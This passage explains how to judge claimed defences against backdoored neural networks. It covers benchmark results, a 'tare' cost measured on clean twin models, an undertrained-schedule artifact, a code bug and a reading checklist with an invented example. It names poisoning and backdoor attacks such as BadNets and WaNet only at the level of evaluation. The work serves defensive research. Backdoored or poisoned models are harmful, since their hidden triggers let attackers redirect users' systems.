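| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| PDB | 22.0 | 62.2 | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9 | 53.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6 | 55.0 | 97.7 | 15.5 |
| Metasift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |

Only Metasift worked on ImageNet-1K, where its models were about as accurate as undefended ones. But it ruined the CIFAR-100 models, even when the data was not poisoned. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so discarding many of them leaves too few to learn from.

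NAD's average ASR of 50.0% on ImageNet-1K does not really measure a backdoor, because the average was also 50.0% on models trained without poison. The repaired networks' accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, so they had probably collapsed and gave every image the same label. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the average was 42.9%, which is what seven runs would give if three had an ASR of 100% and the others 0%.

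The averages also cover different sets of attacks at different poisoning rates. The clean-label attack Narcissus can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100, because each class makes up only 1% of the images, so the averages at 5% leave it out. This may be why NAD's average ASR fell from 33.2% at 1% poisoning to 20.5% at 5%, even though more poison usually helps the attacker.

Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they are. The collapse on ImageNet-1K does not show that repair is impossible there, since three other repair methods worked fairly well on ImageNet in tests by Karim and colleagues.

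NAD lowered the average accuracy of CIFAR-100 models from 79.9% to 68.3% even when they had been trained without poisoned data, so some of the damage was unrelated to backdoors.

### Measuring the cost on a clean twin

Papers usually report the cost of a defence as the accuracy that the backdoored model loses. This figure mixes the cost of removing the backdoor with the effect that the same fine-tuning or pruning would have on any model. To measure that effect separately, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, trained a twin of each backdoored model with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison. They then ran the same defence on both:

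reported cost = accuracy of the backdoored model before the defence − its accuracy after

tare = accuracy of the twin before the defence − its accuracy after

The tare is named after the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the total. BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins in the experiments that used it usually had ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%.

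The table gives results for BadNets on CIFAR-10, averaged over 11 pairs of models. All figures are percentage points of clean accuracy, and a negative loss means accuracy rose.

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
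| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Fine-tuning hardly affected the unpoisoned twin models, so most of its reported performance loss depended on the poisoning. SAU reduced the twins' performance by nearly twice as much as it reduced that of the backdoored models.

The backdoored models started 2.06 points below their twins, so they had less accuracy to lose, and after SAU they were still 0.76 points behind. The negative differences therefore do not mean that removing a backdoor improves a model.

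For the same reason, the difference does not measure only the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues showed this by weakening clean models, training some with a few false labels and others on fewer images. The defences repaired much of the damage from the false labels but not the damage from the missing images. A model's low starting accuracy can therefore change the difference even when there is no backdoor to remove. The tare does not have this problem because it comes entirely from the twin.

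A defence can even appear to improve a model that starts with low accuracy. BackdoorBench trains its WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware models for 100 epochs (passes over the data), but its schedule does not lower the learning rate until after those 100 epochs. The learning rate therefore never falls, and the models remain undertrained until a defence that includes fine-tuning completes their training.

Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the schedule. Under the original, faulty schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of the WaNet twins by 1.84 points on average. When the learning rate fell gradually during training, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. Training the BadNets twins on the faulty schedule changed the defences' average effect from a loss of 0.50 points to a gain of 2.08.

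Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two based a claim of no accuracy loss on these undertrained models. One was the CGD paper, which reported that its defence raised accuracy on WaNet by 3.4 points. In the new tests, CGD also raised the twins' accuracy by 2.43 points, but with the corrected schedule it lowered accuracy by 0.41 points.

### When the same defence gives opposite results

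Whether a defence removes a backdoor can also depend on how the attacker trained the model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two sets of models that had BadNets backdoors, using the same settings and share of clean data for both. The mean ASR afterwards was 1.5% on 11 models from BackdoorBench and 36.9% on eight that they had trained with their own software.

BackdoorBench trained its models for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while the other set was trained for 40 epochs at 0.1. When Xu and colleagues copied both of BackdoorBench's settings in their own software, the ASR after fine-tuning was 2.0%. When they copied only the learning rate, it was 13.2%. The number of epochs therefore seems to matter too, but each test used only three models. The longer training also produced a slightly weaker backdoor, with an ASR of 90% before the repair instead of about 95%, which may explain part of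 the difference.

Changing the attack had a larger effect. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each removed BadNets from all 11 BackdoorBench models. Against four other attacks, including Blended, they succeeded in only one of 69 tests.

Details of the defence matter as well. Xu and colleagues initially fine-tuned NAD's teacher at a learning rate too low to remove its backdoor, and NAD failed on all 14 of their models. With a higher learning rate for the teacher, it failed on only one, where the ASR was 13.8%. Anyone who saw only the first result would have blamed the method. (A poor teacher is not always fatal, since the student in one test by Li and colleagues kept much less of the backdoor than its teacher.)

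They also found a mistake in their code that had made the defences look better. The attacker and the defender selected images with the same random numbers, so the defender's clean data consisted of exactly the images the attacker had poisoned, now with correct labels. After they corrected this, successful repairs in their main experiment fell from 47 to 37 out of 48.

### A checklist for reading a claimed defence

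Six questions catch most of these problems:

1. What does the defence cost a clean twin, and how much clean data does it use? Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of models without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, and by 0.28 points with all of it.
2. How much do the results vary between runs? When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. Xu and colleagues applied fine-mixing to a language model with three different random selections of clean examples. It cost 8.60 points on a knowledge test with one selection, and slightly raised the score with the other two.
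3. What happens to accuracy on the target class? Overall accuracy barely reflects it. With ten classes of equal size, a loss of 20 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only two points. With 1,000 classes, it lowers it by 0.02.
4. How well did the attack work before the defence? WaNet reached an ASR of only 37% to 75% in three of 11 BackdoorBench runs, although clean accuracy was normal. On ImageNet-1K, the attack AdvDoor had an ASR below 0.1% with no defence at all, so any defence would have seemed to stop it.
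5. Did the researchers tune the defence without using the trigger? BackdoorBench sets ANP's pruning threshold by measuring the ASR on triggered test images, which a real user does not have. Under a rule that used only clean images, ANP's tare for BadNets rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.
6. How much computation does it need? PDB was one of three defences that failed to finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K.

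In this invented example, a paper compares two defences that repair classifiers with ten equally common classes. The paper ranks defence A first because it has the lower final attack success rate (ASR) and raises accuracy.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models tested | 1 | 5 |
| ASR before | 58% | 97% |
| ASR after | 1% | 4% on average, 9% at worst |
| Clean accuracy | 90.0% → 91.5% | 93.0% → 91.8% |
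| Clean accuracy of the twin | 91.5% → 93.5% | 94.0% → 93.2% |
| Accuracy on the target class | 90% → 70% | 93% → 90% |
| Basis for choosing the settings | ASR on triggered test images | Accuracy on clean images |
| Computing time | 6 hours | 20 minutes |

Defence A faced a much weaker attack. It was also tested on only one model, which is too few to show how much the result would vary. The same model without the backdoor gained 2.0 points, so the backdoored model's 1.5-point gain probably comes from further training that would have helped any undertrained model.

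The target class is more worrying because its accuracy fell by 20 points while the average for the other nine classes rose from 90.0% to 93.9%. The repaired model may now predict the target class less often in general, which would lower the ASR even if the trigger still had some influence. The researchers also used the trigger to choose the settings, so a user who doesn't know it might not achieve an ASR of 1%.

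The evidence for Defence B is stronger. It was tested against a strong attack on five models, and its settings did not depend on the trigger. The backdoored model lost 1.2 points and its clean twin lost 0.8, so the defence would probably cause much of this loss even without a backdoor. A user with only one model to repair should allow for the worst result, 9%. Neither defence's ASR covers alternative triggers.

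The table does not prove that B is better, because the two defences repaired different models. Running both on the same five models, with settings chosen from clean images alone, would give a fair comparison.
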